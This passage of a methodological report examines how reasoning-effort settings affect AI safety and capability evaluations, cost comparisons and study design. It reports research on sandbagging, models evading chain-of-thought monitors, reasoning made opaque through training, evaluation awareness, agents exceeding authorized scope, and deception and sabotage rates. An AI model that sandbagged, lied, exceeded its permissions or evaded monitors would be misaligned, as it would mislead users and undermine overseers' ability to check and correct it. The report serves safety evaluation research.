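Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe a related mistake in their own earlier work. In one test, a prompt gave a model a reason to answer badly on purpose (sandbagging), and a monitor looked for signs of this in the model's reasoning. Late in training, the model almost stopped sandbagging, which made the monitor's score seem to collapse. The researchers had kept every question on which the prompt appeared to have an effect. When the true effect is zero, roughly half of the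 questions pass that filter by chance, so the monitor was marked down for missing sandbagging that mostly hadn't happened. The researchers now select questions using 60% of the samples, compute the score on the rest, and withhold the result if fewer than 10% of the questions qualify.

#### Two versions of maximum effort

In another batch at max effort with the same 18 dilemmas, Opus 5 reasoned on 492 of 720 draws, or 68.3%, rather than 21.8%. That batch used Korean prompts instead of English ones and turned reasoning on explicitly instead of relying on the default. The researchers can't say which of these differences mattered. When they changed only the prompt language for Opus 4.8, the model reasoned on 21% of draws in Korean and 78% in English, a larger difference than the full range of effort levels produced in Opus 5.

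The client that sends a request can also matter more than reasoning. Opus 4.8 had a concentration of 0.34 when the researchers ran it through Claude Code and 0.66 through Anthropic's API, both with reasoning off. With reasoning on at max effort, the API result was 0.64. A study that compared Claude Code without reasoning to the API with reasoning would probably have credited the large increase to reasoning, which had contributed nothing to it. The client also affected refusals. Opus 4.8 declined to choose in 10.3% of draws through the API and never through Claude Code.

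### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Safety teams use monitors, usually other models, to read a model's reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. Guan and colleagues call a model monitorable if a monitor can accurately predict some property of its behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. Their basic score is

share of true cases flagged × share of other cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest work scores 0.76, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

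Higher effort generally produced longer reasoning and a higher score. The researchers plotted the score against reasoning length, so the results also show whether the effort setting changed how long the model reasoned. Monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers did much worse than those that saw its reasoning, so the additional text plausibly helps because it contains evidence about what the model is doing.

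Length is only part of the explanation, though. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model during training for reasoning that would make its later actions hard to predict. Its score fell at first mainly because its reasoning became much shorter. Later the length stabilized, but the score kept falling as the reasoning filled with meaningless words.

The tests also don't score the same cases at every effort level. Some measure whether the monitor can tell how the model solved a mathematics or physics problem, and these use only problems the model got right. At higher effort the model presumably solves harder problems, whose solutions may take more explaining, so part of the increase could come from the change in problems. It would help to compare only the problems solved at every level, as Sun and colleagues did for cost.

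The monitor's own effort level also matters. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reasoning models were better monitors at higher effort, and that the benefit was larger when they could read the other model's reasoning. Most of its tests used GPT-5 Thinking at high effort as the monitor, so a team that runs its monitor at low effort to save money shouldn't expect the same scores.

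OpenAI suggests that a company that would otherwise run a large model at low effort could run a smaller one at higher effort, with only slightly lower capability and reasoning that is easier to monitor. This would require more computation. OpenAI trained a series of models of different sizes to test the idea, but it trained each only once, and one was a clear outlier.

A model can become easier to monitor while behaving worse. Suppose the model lies in 18% of runs at low effort and 30% at high effort, and the invented group's monitor catches 60% of the lies at low effort and 80% at high. Undetected lies would fall from 7.2% to 6.0% of runs even though the model lies more often. A company with a monitor might therefore prefer high effort, while one without a monitor should prefer low.

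Some lies may also leave little trace in a model's reasoning at any effort level. Among the tests of cheating, sabotage and similar misbehaviour, the monitor missed the largest share of cases in those where missing tools or information made the task impossible and the model only had to claim that it had finished. Guan and colleagues suggest that such a claim needs no reasoning. Falsely telling a customer that an order has shipped is a similar lie, so longer reasoning might not help a monitor much in the invented group's scenarios.

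The relationship between length and monitorability also differs between models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol "across most output token lengths", so shorter reasoning can't account for the decline. In a safety overview of Astra, OpenAI writes that the risk of the model evading monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, and that the evidence comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade them. This doesn't imply that high effort makes Astra's reasoning reliable, because an easy task needs little reasoning at any effort level.

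### The settings behind published safety figures

AI companies publish system cards, which report safety and capability tests of a new model. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows performance as a curve across effort levels instead of a single score, so that readers can see how much effort a result takes. Safety figures often reach the public as single numbers, however, and each of those belongs to some setting:

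| Published result | Setting |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples | High effort |
| GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorized scope in 0% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48% | Sol ran without production safeguards; the announcement of the result names no effort level |
| GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol | Compared at equal output lengths |
| Biosecurity risk scores in *DRYLAB-Bench* | Low for OpenAI's models; no level sent to Claude models |

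Forkast reported the evaluation-awareness figure, which comes from Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The figure covers only one effort level, so it doesn't show whether higher effort makes Astra more aware of being tested. A second figure could also be hard to interpret. If researchers detect awareness by reading the model's written reasoning, a lower rate at low effort might only mean that the model wrote less.

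The 0% and 48% come from a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI presents the result as evidence that Astra is its most aligned model. Agents at high effort often take more steps, and every extra step is another opportunity to exceed their permissions, so a rate of 0% at one effort level can't establish the rate at another, though a gap this large may well hold at every level. In a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI presumably means different situations by "settings", but the caution applies equally to effort levels.

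*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tried to keep its comparison fair by setting effort to low wherever a vendor allowed it, but the models may have run under unequal conditions. The paper reports that Claude Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reject an effort argument, so none was sent. Anthropic documents an effort setting for these models, which suggests that the request used the wrong format or passed through software that didn't support it. All three default to high effort. If those defaults applied, the benchmark compared OpenAI's models at low effort with Claude models at high effort, and Opus 4.8 ran without reasoning, since it reasons only on request.

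Low effort could also push a biosecurity score in either direction. It probably makes a model worse at the technical work, which would understate the risk. But if the pattern in gpt-oss holds for other models, low effort also makes a model more likely to go along with a harmful aim it has to infer, which would overstate the risk at higher effort. The authors leave the effect of effort to future work.

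### Whether more effort makes models safer

The evidence doesn't support a general claim that higher effort or turning reasoning on makes models safer or less safe. Higher effort made gpt-oss much less likely to fulfil implied harmful requests, and reasoning made the models tested by Yuan and colleagues more honest. But turning reasoning on made Qwen3-32B answer harmful requests more often in one study, and all six models tested by Wu and colleagues gave in to a pushy teammate more often at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol also looked up stored answers far more often at xhigh effort than at low. Tallying these results would be pointless because they concern different outcomes in different models, and some studies varied effort while others switched reasoning on and off.

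There is decent support for two narrower claims: raising the effort of gpt-oss above low makes it less likely to fulfil a harmful aim that isn't stated outright, and longer reasoning generally makes the tested models easier to monitor. Neither establishes that the additional reasoning caused the change in a model's behaviour.

The results may be mixed because higher effort often helps a model find things that aren't obvious, and whether this makes it safer depends on what there is to find. That was the harmful purpose of a request in the long texts and a stored copy of the answer in the coding benchmark. If so, whether higher effort improves safety depends on the task at least as much as on the model, and a safety team can't predict the effect on a new task from the effort level alone.

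## Comparing models from different vendors

Suppose the invented group repeats its study on a second vendor's model. At high effort, the original model lies in 30% of runs and the new one in 24%, so the new one looks more honest. At low effort, the rates are 18% and 20%, so the new one looks less honest. The ranking depends on the effort level, and one vendor's "high" isn't necessarily equivalent to another's. Vendors calibrate the levels separately for each model, and Anthropic's levels also govern tool calls and visible text. Researchers therefore can't assume that two models set to "high" are being tested under the same conditions.

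The group could make the comparison equal in some other respect, but every choice leaves something free to vary:

| Basis | What it makes equal | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | The word in the request | Reasoning, tokens, cost and time |
| Each vendor's default | The user's choice, which is to change nothing | Whatever the vendors chose, including whether the model reasons |
| Each model's best level | The aim of getting the highest score | Resources used, and the number of levels tried |
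| Equal tokens | The count on the bill | Text per token and computation per token |
| Equal cost | The amount paid | Prices, discounts and profit margins |
| Equal time | The wait | Hardware and load |
| Equal computation | The number of arithmetic operations | How well each model uses them |

### Defaults and best levels

Running each model at its default setting is reasonable in a study of how a product behaves for the public, because most users may never change the setting. But defaults range from no reasoning to max effort, so a difference between two models may reflect only how their vendors balance quality against speed.

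Comparing models at their best-scoring levels suits a test for dangerous capabilities, but it ignores how much compute each model uses and favours models with more levels. Suppose a model has four levels with the same true accuracy of 70%, and the benchmark has 100 tasks. Each score then has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the four scores would be about 4.7 points too high on average, while a model with only one level would have no such upward bias. Using the same tasks at every level makes the errors partly correlated, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

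### A comparison at the shared "high" level

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, compared models both at their best levels and at a shared label. The task was to pick the meaning of a word in its context from a list of dictionary senses, such as whether "fields" around a church are enclosed farmland or an open plain. The test had 4,861 items. The headline table gives each model family at its best-scoring level, and a later table compares the top three vendors at high:

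| Vendor | Best level | Cost per million items | At high | Cost per million items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 at xhigh: 95.6% | $10,700 | GPT-5.5: 95.2% | $7,718 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 at xhigh: 95.2% | $14,555 | Claude Opus 4.8: 94.2% | $5,243 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro at high: 94.9% | $7,227 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 94.9% | $7,227 |

At high effort, the three models score within 1.0 point of each other. Philippov and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5's lead doesn't come from having one more effort level than Gemini, and that the ranking is the same as in the headline table. However, Anthropic drops from second to third because the later table replaces Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. The order is the same only if Opus 4.8, with its best score of 94.6%, also represents Anthropic in the headline table. The Fable 5 row also includes answers from Opus 4.8, which handled the 297 items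 that Fable 5's safety filter declined.

The researchers also write that comparisons are valid only within one effort level, but their own cost figures give little support to this rule. With both models set to high, GPT-5.5 cost 47% more than Opus 4.8, and 2.7 times as much when the prompt was shorter. The shared label therefore didn't equalize spending or even keep the cost ratio constant. Part of the 47% gap could come from prices, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 reasoned more.

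"High" also affects each model differently. Going from low to high raised GPT-5 Nano's accuracy from 77.0% to 84.3% and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's from 92.2% to 91.8%, a decline small enough to be chance. In a comparison at high, GPT-5 Nano's score is therefore its highest, while Sonnet 5's is tied for its lowest.

The same data contain a better argument for GPT-5.5's lead. At low effort, it scored 95.0% for $5,040, which was cheaper and more accurate than Opus 4.8 at high effort. At medium effort, it scored 95.2% for $6,077, which was cheaper and slightly more accurate than Gemini at high effort. The lead over Gemini is small enough to be chance, but neither comparison depends on treating the vendors' effort levels as equivalent.

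### Equal tokens

The same token budget can allow different amounts of text for different model families, because they use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If one tokenizer turns a passage into 1,000 tokens and another turns it into 1,300, a budget of 10,000 tokens gives the second model about 23% less text. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* therefore distinguishes native tokens, which come from the model's own tokenizer and usually determine the price, from a common unit based on an OpenAI tokenizer. It uses the common unit to compare speeds.

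Converting native tokens to a common unit requires the text, so researchers can't convert or check the billed token counts for hidden reasoning. *The Price of Thought* (2026), a study of trading with language models, doesn't add up tokens across providers and warns that the counts "should not be compared as identical units of cognition".

Models can also need very different numbers of tokens for the same work. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one AIME problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Both models took a similar approach, got the right answer and wrote visible solutions of similar length. To equalize the tokens on this problem, a researcher would have to interrupt Gemini early or keep GPT-5.2 going after it had finished, and neither would show how the model normally reasons.

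### Equal cost

Comparing models at equal cost shows buyers which one performs best for the money. It also avoids the tokenizer problem, because the bill already reflects how each vendor counts tokens. Researchers have to measure the cost, though, because list prices predict it poorly.

Chen and colleagues defined a model's list price as its price per million input tokens plus its price per million output tokens. They ran eight models on a set of tasks and checked whether the model with the lower list price also had the lower bill. The revised version of May 2026 compares each of the 28 pairs of models on 12 tasks, giving 336 comparisons. The model with the lower list price cost more in 32% of them. For instance, Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more to run on the full set of tasks.

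The main reason is that models differ in how much they reason. In the first version, from March, 55 of 252 comparisons were reversed. Leaving reasoning tokens out of the bill reduced the average number of reversals per task from 6.1 to 1.8. The May version also includes agents, for which the number of turns matters. One model could take ten times as many turns as another on the same task.

The models in the March version, however, ran at unequal settings. GPT-5.2 ran at high effort, GPT-5 Mini at medium effort and Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning off. The paper describes Gemini's reasoning as not configurable, but Google documents levels for both Gemini models, so they presumably ran at their defaults. Based on the costs Chen and colleagues list, 25 of the 55 reversals involve Haiku, and excluding it lowers the share of reversals from 22% to 16%. The most extreme reversal, in which Gemini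 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku despite a lower list price, compares a model that reasoned with one that didn't. Among the models that reasoned, the largest gap the paper highlights is 6.2-fold.

Price lists were still misleading often enough to support the main warning. But *The Price of Thinking* doesn't show that any of these models is inherently expensive, because it used a single reasoning setting per model and analysed cost separately from quality. At a lower setting, a model with a surprisingly large bill might have been cheap and nearly as accurate.

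Costs also vary between identical requests. When Chen and colleagues ran 60 mathematics problems six times each on three models, the longest run of a problem used, on average, 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and 9.7 times as many in the worst case. Matching two models on cost therefore requires enough runs of each to get a stable average.

#### What the bill includes

An agent's cost depends heavily on how much of its input comes from the provider's cache. In *Think or Remember* (2026), a million input tokens cost $0.40 normally and $0.08 from the cache. If 90% of the input comes from the cache, the average price is $0.112 per million tokens, so an agent can cost far less than its token count suggests. A setting can also reverse a cost ranking. *Think or Remember* compared two programs that manage an agent's history. In a first, very small set of runs, one program cost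 38% less than the other when the agent kept its earlier reasoning and 56% more when it didn't.

Token prices can affect the cost of a run more than the number of tokens the agent reads. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) found that the cheapest configuration it tested read 2.6 times as many input tokens per run as OpenAI's Astra at medium effort, but cost about 2% as much. Claude Fable 5.1 read less than Claude Opus 5.5 but cost more, because its prices were 2.5 times as high and less of its input came from the cache.

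Prices also reflect business decisions. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) attributes list prices to the model's architecture, the provider's operating costs and capacity, discounts, and market positioning. A vendor that sells below cost to win customers would look efficient in a comparison at equal cost, though its model might use more computation than its rivals' models.

Such comparisons go out of date quickly. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), reasoning models went from 83 times the price of other models to 0.51 times within two quarters, mainly because of competition from DeepSeek-R1. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) chose a model for each of 21 kinds of request, usually by cost. Eight of its 14 models had recorded prices that were conditional, about to expire, newly cut or different from those of the gateway it used. Different prices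 could have changed up to 16 of the 21 choices, even if the models' outputs had stayed the same.

### The cost of a correct answer

Cost and accuracy can be combined in one number. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the cost-of-pass of model m on problem p as

v(m, p) = C(m, p) / R(m, p)

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R the probability that an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model needs 1/R attempts on average before the first success, and each costs C. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time has a cost-of-pass of 40 cents. If it can never solve the problem, the cost-of-pass is infinite.

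Cost-of-pass is calculated for each problem separately, and averaging costs and success rates across problems before dividing can change the result considerably. Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents, and a model solves one problem every time and another 20% of the time. Its cost-of-pass is 10 cents on the first and 50 cents on the second, an average of 30 cents. Dividing the average cost by the average success rate of 60% gives only 16.7 cents. *The Price of Thinking* calculates this second figure, which is the cost per correct answer when the model attempts each problem once, not the average cost of getting each problem solved.

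To keep averages finite, Erol and colleagues included the option of paying a human expert and counted the cost of the model or the expert, whichever was cheaper, on each problem. They found that small models were cheapest for simple arithmetic and reasoning models for hard mathematics. For two-digit addition, the cost was $0.000048 with Llama-3.1-8B and $0.019 with OpenAI's o1, about 400 times as much. On the 2024 AIME, it was $15.33 with the Llama model and $2.03 with o3-mini. These models are old by now, but the pattern shows why one cost ranking can't serve for every task.

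Cost-of-pass assumes that someone can recognize a correct answer and stop there. That assumption holds for a program with good tests, but a company that asks a model for medical advice may not know which attempt was right. The measure also counts the cost of a wrong answer as only the price of another attempt, which makes a cheap, unreliable model look better than it should wherever mistakes do harm.

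### Equal time and equal computation

When a task has a deadline, it is natural to compare models at equal time, but the time a model takes depends heavily on who runs it. Artificial Analysis compared 15 hosts running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort. The average task took 0.9 minutes on Cerebras, 16.6 minutes on Together AI and 86 minutes on DeepInfra. The cost per task varied about tenfold, from $0.07 to $0.76. The hosts all offered the same model and effort level, so most of the difference in time comes from hardware, software and load.

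A researcher testing a closed model can't choose the hardware and doesn't know how many other customers are using it, so the model might get more reasoning done in a minute at night than during office hours. The comparison also depends on which time is measured. Artificial Analysis separately measures the time to the first token, to the first token of the answer and to the complete response. A model that reasons at length can do well on the first measure and badly on the other two.

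Comparing models at equal computation would remove the effects of prices and server load. Researchers can roughly estimate how much computation an open-weight model uses. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, plus some work that grows with the length of the text. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for each token, which can be a small part of the total. By this estimate, 10,000 tokens from a model with 5 billion active parameters take about as much computation as 1,000 tokens from one with 50 billion.

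Vendors of closed models generally don't publish the number of active parameters, so outsiders can't make this calculation. Price is a poor substitute, because *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* found different prices for models with similar numbers of active parameters. Even an exact figure would be a poor measure of reasoning, because a large model may do work within each token that a small model would have to write out.

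### How the main comparison sites choose settings

Four organizations whose results appear widely in discussions of AI progress handle settings differently.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that all models run under "identical conditions", but output caps and temperatures can vary by model. Each reasoning model gets the largest output cap its maker allows, which reduces the number of cut-off answers, and a temperature of 0.6 unless the maker recommends another. The company lists each effort level as a separate entry, such as "GPT-5.5 (medium)" and "DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Reasoning, Max Effort)". It also reports the effort levels of the models that grade the answers. In one test, the graders are Claude Opus 4.8 at max and two other models at high.

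Artificial Analysis estimates the cost per task from the providers' token counts and current measurements of how much input comes from the cache. It changed this method on July 30, 2026, which slightly raised its estimates, so costs copied from the site before that date aren't fully comparable with later ones.

Epoch AI also includes the effort level in a model's label, such as "GPT-5.5 (xhigh)". But its capabilities index, which combines results from 59 benchmarks, gives each model one score. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes the model's highest result across effort levels and hosts, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. A model's index may therefore combine a result at high effort on one benchmark with a result at xhigh on another, and the model may not perform as well at any single setting as its index suggests. For the benchmarks it runs itself, Epoch AI uses each model's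 default temperature and runs most models several times. It attributes disagreements with other published scores to differences in settings, which other evaluators often don't report.

METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, reports the same kind of time horizon that Greenblatt measured for math problems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives time horizons for AI agents on over a hundred software tasks, at 50% and 80% reliability. The definition of a time horizon doesn't specify an effort level, so each result is specific to the harness and settings used. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on what OpenAI told it about how to get the model to perform at its best (elicitation).

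ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, has the most explicit policy on effort levels. It often tests a model at several levels and promises to disclose and explain any it omits. It usually omits a level because requests time out, which happens more often at higher levels. Public configuration files record the level and the token limits. ARC Prize labels results on its interactive benchmark by harness, because some harnesses let a model keep its hidden reasoning between requests. It calculates costs from retail prices and limits each run to $10,000. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences between neighbouring levels may be due to chance.

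| Organization | Which level counts | Treatment of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Each level is a separate entry | Cost per task, from token counts, prices and cache use |
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | The best result on each benchmark | Not part of the index |
| METR, time horizon | The definition names none | Not part of the definition |
| ARC Prize | Often several, with omissions explained | Retail cost per task, shown next to the score |

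The four policies answer different questions, so one model can rank differently on each site without any of them having made a mistake.

### Comparing whole curves

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each score against its cost and connects a model's levels with a line. Comparing such lines avoids having to pick a single pair of settings. Take two invented models, each with two measured levels:

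| | Lower level | "High" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% at $0.05 per task | 70% at $0.20 per task |
| Model B | 66% at $0.20 per task | 72% at $0.80 per task |

In the table, B leads by 2 points when both models are set to high, but A leads by 4 at an equal cost of $0.20. A vendor could truthfully advertise either result. B at its lower level costs the same as A at high and scores lower, so nobody who can use A at high has a reason to choose B at that level. B at high is still worth considering because it has the best score. Compared with A at high, it solves two more tasks in every hundred for an extra $60, or $30 for each additional task solved.

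A researcher can also compare the models at equal accuracy. Neither model has a level between the two measured ones, but randomly assigning tasks to those two levels gives intermediate scores. Running 60% of tasks on A at high and the rest at its lower level gives an expected score of 66% for an average of $0.14 per task, compared with $0.20 for B. To reach 70%, B has to run two thirds of its tasks at high, which brings its average to $0.60 per task, compared with $0.20 for A. A is cheaper at every score that both models can reach.

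These conclusions depend on the vendors' prices. If B's vendor cut its prices by 75%, B would score 66% for $0.05 and 72% for $0.20, and would beat A at both costs with the same answers. A published curve therefore needs the date and the prices, and preferably the token counts, so that others can recalculate it.

The scores need error margins too. With 500 tasks and independent errors, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3 points, so neither lead is convincing. A's 4-point lead would take about 1,100 tasks to reach two standard errors, and B's 2-point lead about 4,100. Fewer tasks are usually needed if both models run the same tasks and their results are compared on each one.

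The measured points don't show what happens outside their range. A gained 10 points when its cost quadrupled, but that doesn't establish that it would reach 80% at $0.80, well above B. Its score could stay at 71% or fall, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on Terminal-Bench between high and xhigh when Sun and colleagues tested it. A may not have a level that costs $0.80. If B had a lower level that cost $0.05, it might score 64% and beat A at that price. The two curves share only one measured cost, $0.20, so the data support the claim that A is better at that price, but not that either model is better at every budget.

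## Choosing, checking and reporting settings in a study

The right effort level for a study depends on what the researchers want to claim. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to first define what they want to measure and then choose a reasoning effort that fits.

### From the claim to the setting

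| Claim | Setting it needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| This is the most the model can do | The highest useful level and an ample output cap | Cut-off runs, refusals, choosing the level on the reported items |
| Users of this product will see this | The product's default, run through the product | Calling the API instead, or a default that changes midway |
| The model rarely does this | Every level that users can select | Testing only one level |
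| More reasoning causes this | A treatment that changes reasoning and little else | Changes in tool calls, visible text or the prompt |

A model's highest effort level isn't always the most useful one. Anthropic recommends max for measuring the ceiling of Claude Fable 5.2, but says it often gains little over xhigh. GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer Terminal-Bench tasks at xhigh than at high. A researcher therefore has to run a sweep to find the best level, but shouldn't report the winning score from that sweep, because picking the best of several noisy scores overstates the model's performance.

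NAAIMES recommends separate sets of items: two to five items for first experiments, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning the settings, and 20% to 30% for the final result. Those shares suit a team that is rewriting prompts, but choosing among five effort levels requires fewer tuning items. With 500 items and a score of 70%, a final set of 125 items gives a standard error of 4.1 points. Choosing the level on 100 items and reporting on the other 400 lowers the standard error to 2.3 points. With the smaller tuning set, a team might pick the second-best level by mistake, but probably only when the top two are nearly tied. NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

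A claim that a model rarely misbehaves has to hold at the effort level where it misbehaves most, and nobody knows in advance which level that is. If a team sees no sabotage in 300 independent runs at high effort, the 95% upper confidence limit on the sabotage rate at that level is about 1%. Those runs set no limit on the rate at medium or max effort, so the team has to test each level or restrict its claim to high effort.

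### A comparison within one model

For a comparison of effort levels on one model, a sound procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the model version and the host, and turn off any fallback to another model.
2. Send every setting explicitly, including those that match the default.
3. Run every level the model offers on a small set of items.
4. Put the calls for all conditions into one random order.
5. Run items more than once under each condition.
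6. Include one condition twice, with identical settings.
7. Record reasoning tokens, visible length, tool calls and whether the output was cut off, for every run.

Sending settings explicitly protects a study from defaults that differ between models. For example, setting `reasoning.context` to `current_turn` on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 makes it treat reasoning from earlier turns as GPT-5.5 does. Researchers should also save each request as sent by the last program they control, because an evaluation framework may translate the settings before sending them.

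The small sweep shows whether the effort levels differ when the model is accessed this way. For an open-weight model, the researcher can also compare a few scores with the developer's published ones, which NAAIMES recommends for detecting a host that serves a model badly. For gpt-oss-120b, one pass over the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME would easily distinguish low from high effort, but distinguishing medium from high would take several passes.

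Repeated runs show how much the model varies on a single item, but new items usually add more information. Let B be the variance of the true effect across items, W the variance that comes from chance in the runs, n the number of items and m the number of runs per item and condition. The variance of the estimated effect is

B/n + W/(nm)

Suppose B is 0.04 and W is 0.20. Running 500 items once per condition gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Running 100 items five times per condition takes the same number of runs but gives 2.8 points. Repeats are worthwhile when good items are scarce, or when the claim concerns particular items. The analysis then has to treat runs of the same item as related. NIST, the US standards institute, describes one method in its report AI 800-3, which applies generalized linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models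 estimate each item's difficulty and separate the sources of variation.

The duplicated condition checks the whole procedure. In *The Price of Thinking*, two conditions that were supposed to be identical had median reasoning lengths that differed by 7%, counting only the calls with reasoning. One duplicate provides only a single comparison, so it can't replace a confidence interval. It is more useful for exposing problems, such as a server that slowed down halfway through or a script that sent the wrong field.

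### Running the manipulation check

Suppose the invented group turns its 500 scenarios into agent tasks, and runs each once at low effort and twice at high:

| | Low | High | High, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reasoning tokens | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,080 |
| Median reasoning tokens | 700 | 2,400 | 2,350 |
| Runs without any reasoning | 22% | 3% | 4% |
| Mean visible tokens | 310 | 335 | 320 |
| Tool calls per run | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
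| Cut-off runs | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Runs with deception, counting cut-off runs as honest | 10% | 16% | 15% |

The label clearly changed the amount of reasoning. The visible output hardly changed in length, since the gap between low and high is only slightly larger than the gap between the two high conditions. The cut-off runs matter little here, because even if all of them had ended in deception, the rate would be 10.2% at low and 18% at high. The two additional tool calls are a real difference between the conditions and limit what the group can conclude about reasoning.

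Before the main run, the group should decide what would count as a successful manipulation. It might require the median to double and at least 80% of scenarios to show more reasoning at high. If the check fails, the group can report that the label barely changed the reasoning on these scenarios. It can't conclude that reasoning has no effect on deception, because it would not have tested that.

If higher effort increases reasoning on only some scenarios, dropping the others can create a spurious effect. If deceptive answers take more tokens to produce, as *Reasoning-Token Spikes* found, the scenarios with the largest increases will include many on which the model happened to deceive at high effort. Keeping only those scenarios raises the measured deception rate at high effort. Choosing scenarios using a pilot and then running them afresh avoids this problem.

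A pilot also reveals items that the model can answer without reasoning. In early tests for *The Price of Thinking*, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort correctly answered two problems from the 2025 AIME with about 10 billed output tokens each, too few to contain any hidden reasoning. On the problems in the same positions in the 2026 contest, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. The model had probably memorized the 2025 answers, and changing the effort level can't show how much reasoning contributes to a memorized answer.

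### The effort label as an instrument

To turn its table into an estimate of what reasoning does, the group could use the effort label as an instrument and divide the rise in deception by the number of additional reasoning tokens:

(E[Y | high] − E[Y | low]) / (E[R | high] − E[R | low])

where Y is 1 for a run with deception and R is the number of reasoning tokens. Deception rises from 10% to 16% as reasoning grows from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, so the estimate is 6 points divided by 2,000 tokens, or 3 points per 1,000. With 500 independent runs per condition, the 95% interval is roughly 0.9 to 5.1.

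The method depends on three conditions. First, the label must be unrelated to everything else that affects deception, which random assignment ensures. Second, the label must change reasoning substantially. If reasoning had grown only from 1,000 to 1,020 tokens and deception had risen by 2 points by chance, the formula would return 100 points per 1,000 tokens. The manipulation check rules out such a small change in the group's data. Third, the label must affect deception only through reasoning, and the tool calls make this doubtful.

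Let β be the effect of 1,000 more reasoning tokens and γ the effect of one more tool call, both in percentage points. If the label adds 2,000 tokens and, separately, two tool calls, then

6 = 2β + 2γ

The formula returns 3 in each of the following cases. If each tool call adds 2 points, because the agent finds material that gives it a reason to lie, 1,000 tokens of reasoning add only 1 point. If each call adds 3 points, the reasoning adds nothing. If each call subtracts 1 point, because the agent finds the facts it would otherwise have invented, the reasoning adds 4.

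If the agent made more tool calls because it reasoned for longer, those calls are part of reasoning's effect, and the estimate of 3 correctly includes them. If the effort label increased the calls directly, the estimate is wrong. Claude models do have a direct effect, since Anthropic documents that effort affects tool calls even when the model isn't reasoning. OpenAI describes effort only as a control on reasoning, so the objection is weaker for its models, though nobody outside the company can rule out a direct effect.

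Comparing only runs with the same number of tool calls doesn't solve the problem, because it would compare different scenarios across effort levels. A run with four calls is typical at low effort, but at high effort it probably comes from an unusually easy scenario.

A third effort level helps a little. Suppose that going from low to medium adds 500 tokens and 1.5 calls and raises deception by 3.5 points, while going from medium to high adds 1,500 tokens and 0.5 calls and raises it by 2.5 points. Solving the two equations gives a β of 1 point per 1,000 tokens and a γ of 2 points per call. This works only if both effects are linear and the label changes nothing else that matters. It also needs far more runs, because it relies on the difference between two small differences. Linearity is a strong assumption, since at 3 points per 1,000 tokens, a model that reasoned for 33,000 tokens would deceive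 in an impossible 106% of runs.

It is better to change the experiment. The group could take away the tools, but it would then be studying a different task. It could instead vary effort only at the decisive reply to the customer. Several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, accept a new effort level partway through a conversation, so the group could run every agent at low effort until just before that reply, then randomly assign low or high effort to the reply and allow no further tool calls. The agents in both conditions would have read the same files, which would remove the most obvious rival explanation. The result would apply to reasoning about the final reply, not to a whole run at high effort, and the effort label could still affect the reply directly.

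### Ways around vendor settings

With an open-weight model, researchers can set the length of reasoning themselves. They can randomly assign each scenario a limit of 250, 1,000 or 4,000 tokens and force the reasoning to end there. They can also read the reasoning, keep the prompt constant and store the weights, so that no vendor can change the model during the study. They could add a condition that replaces the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length. If deception changed as much as it did with real reasoning, the content of the reasoning wouldn't explain the change.

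This approach takes hardware and engineering time, and it is somewhat artificial, since a chain of reasoning that a program cuts off differs from a short one that the model planned. The results also may not carry over to closed models, whose developers trained them differently and don't publish how. Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning raised honesty in several open model families and in Gemini, so the direction of an effect can transfer, though its size is less likely to. Researchers can test the transfer by running the same scenarios on the closed model at several effort levels, and should restrict their claim to the open model if the results disagree.

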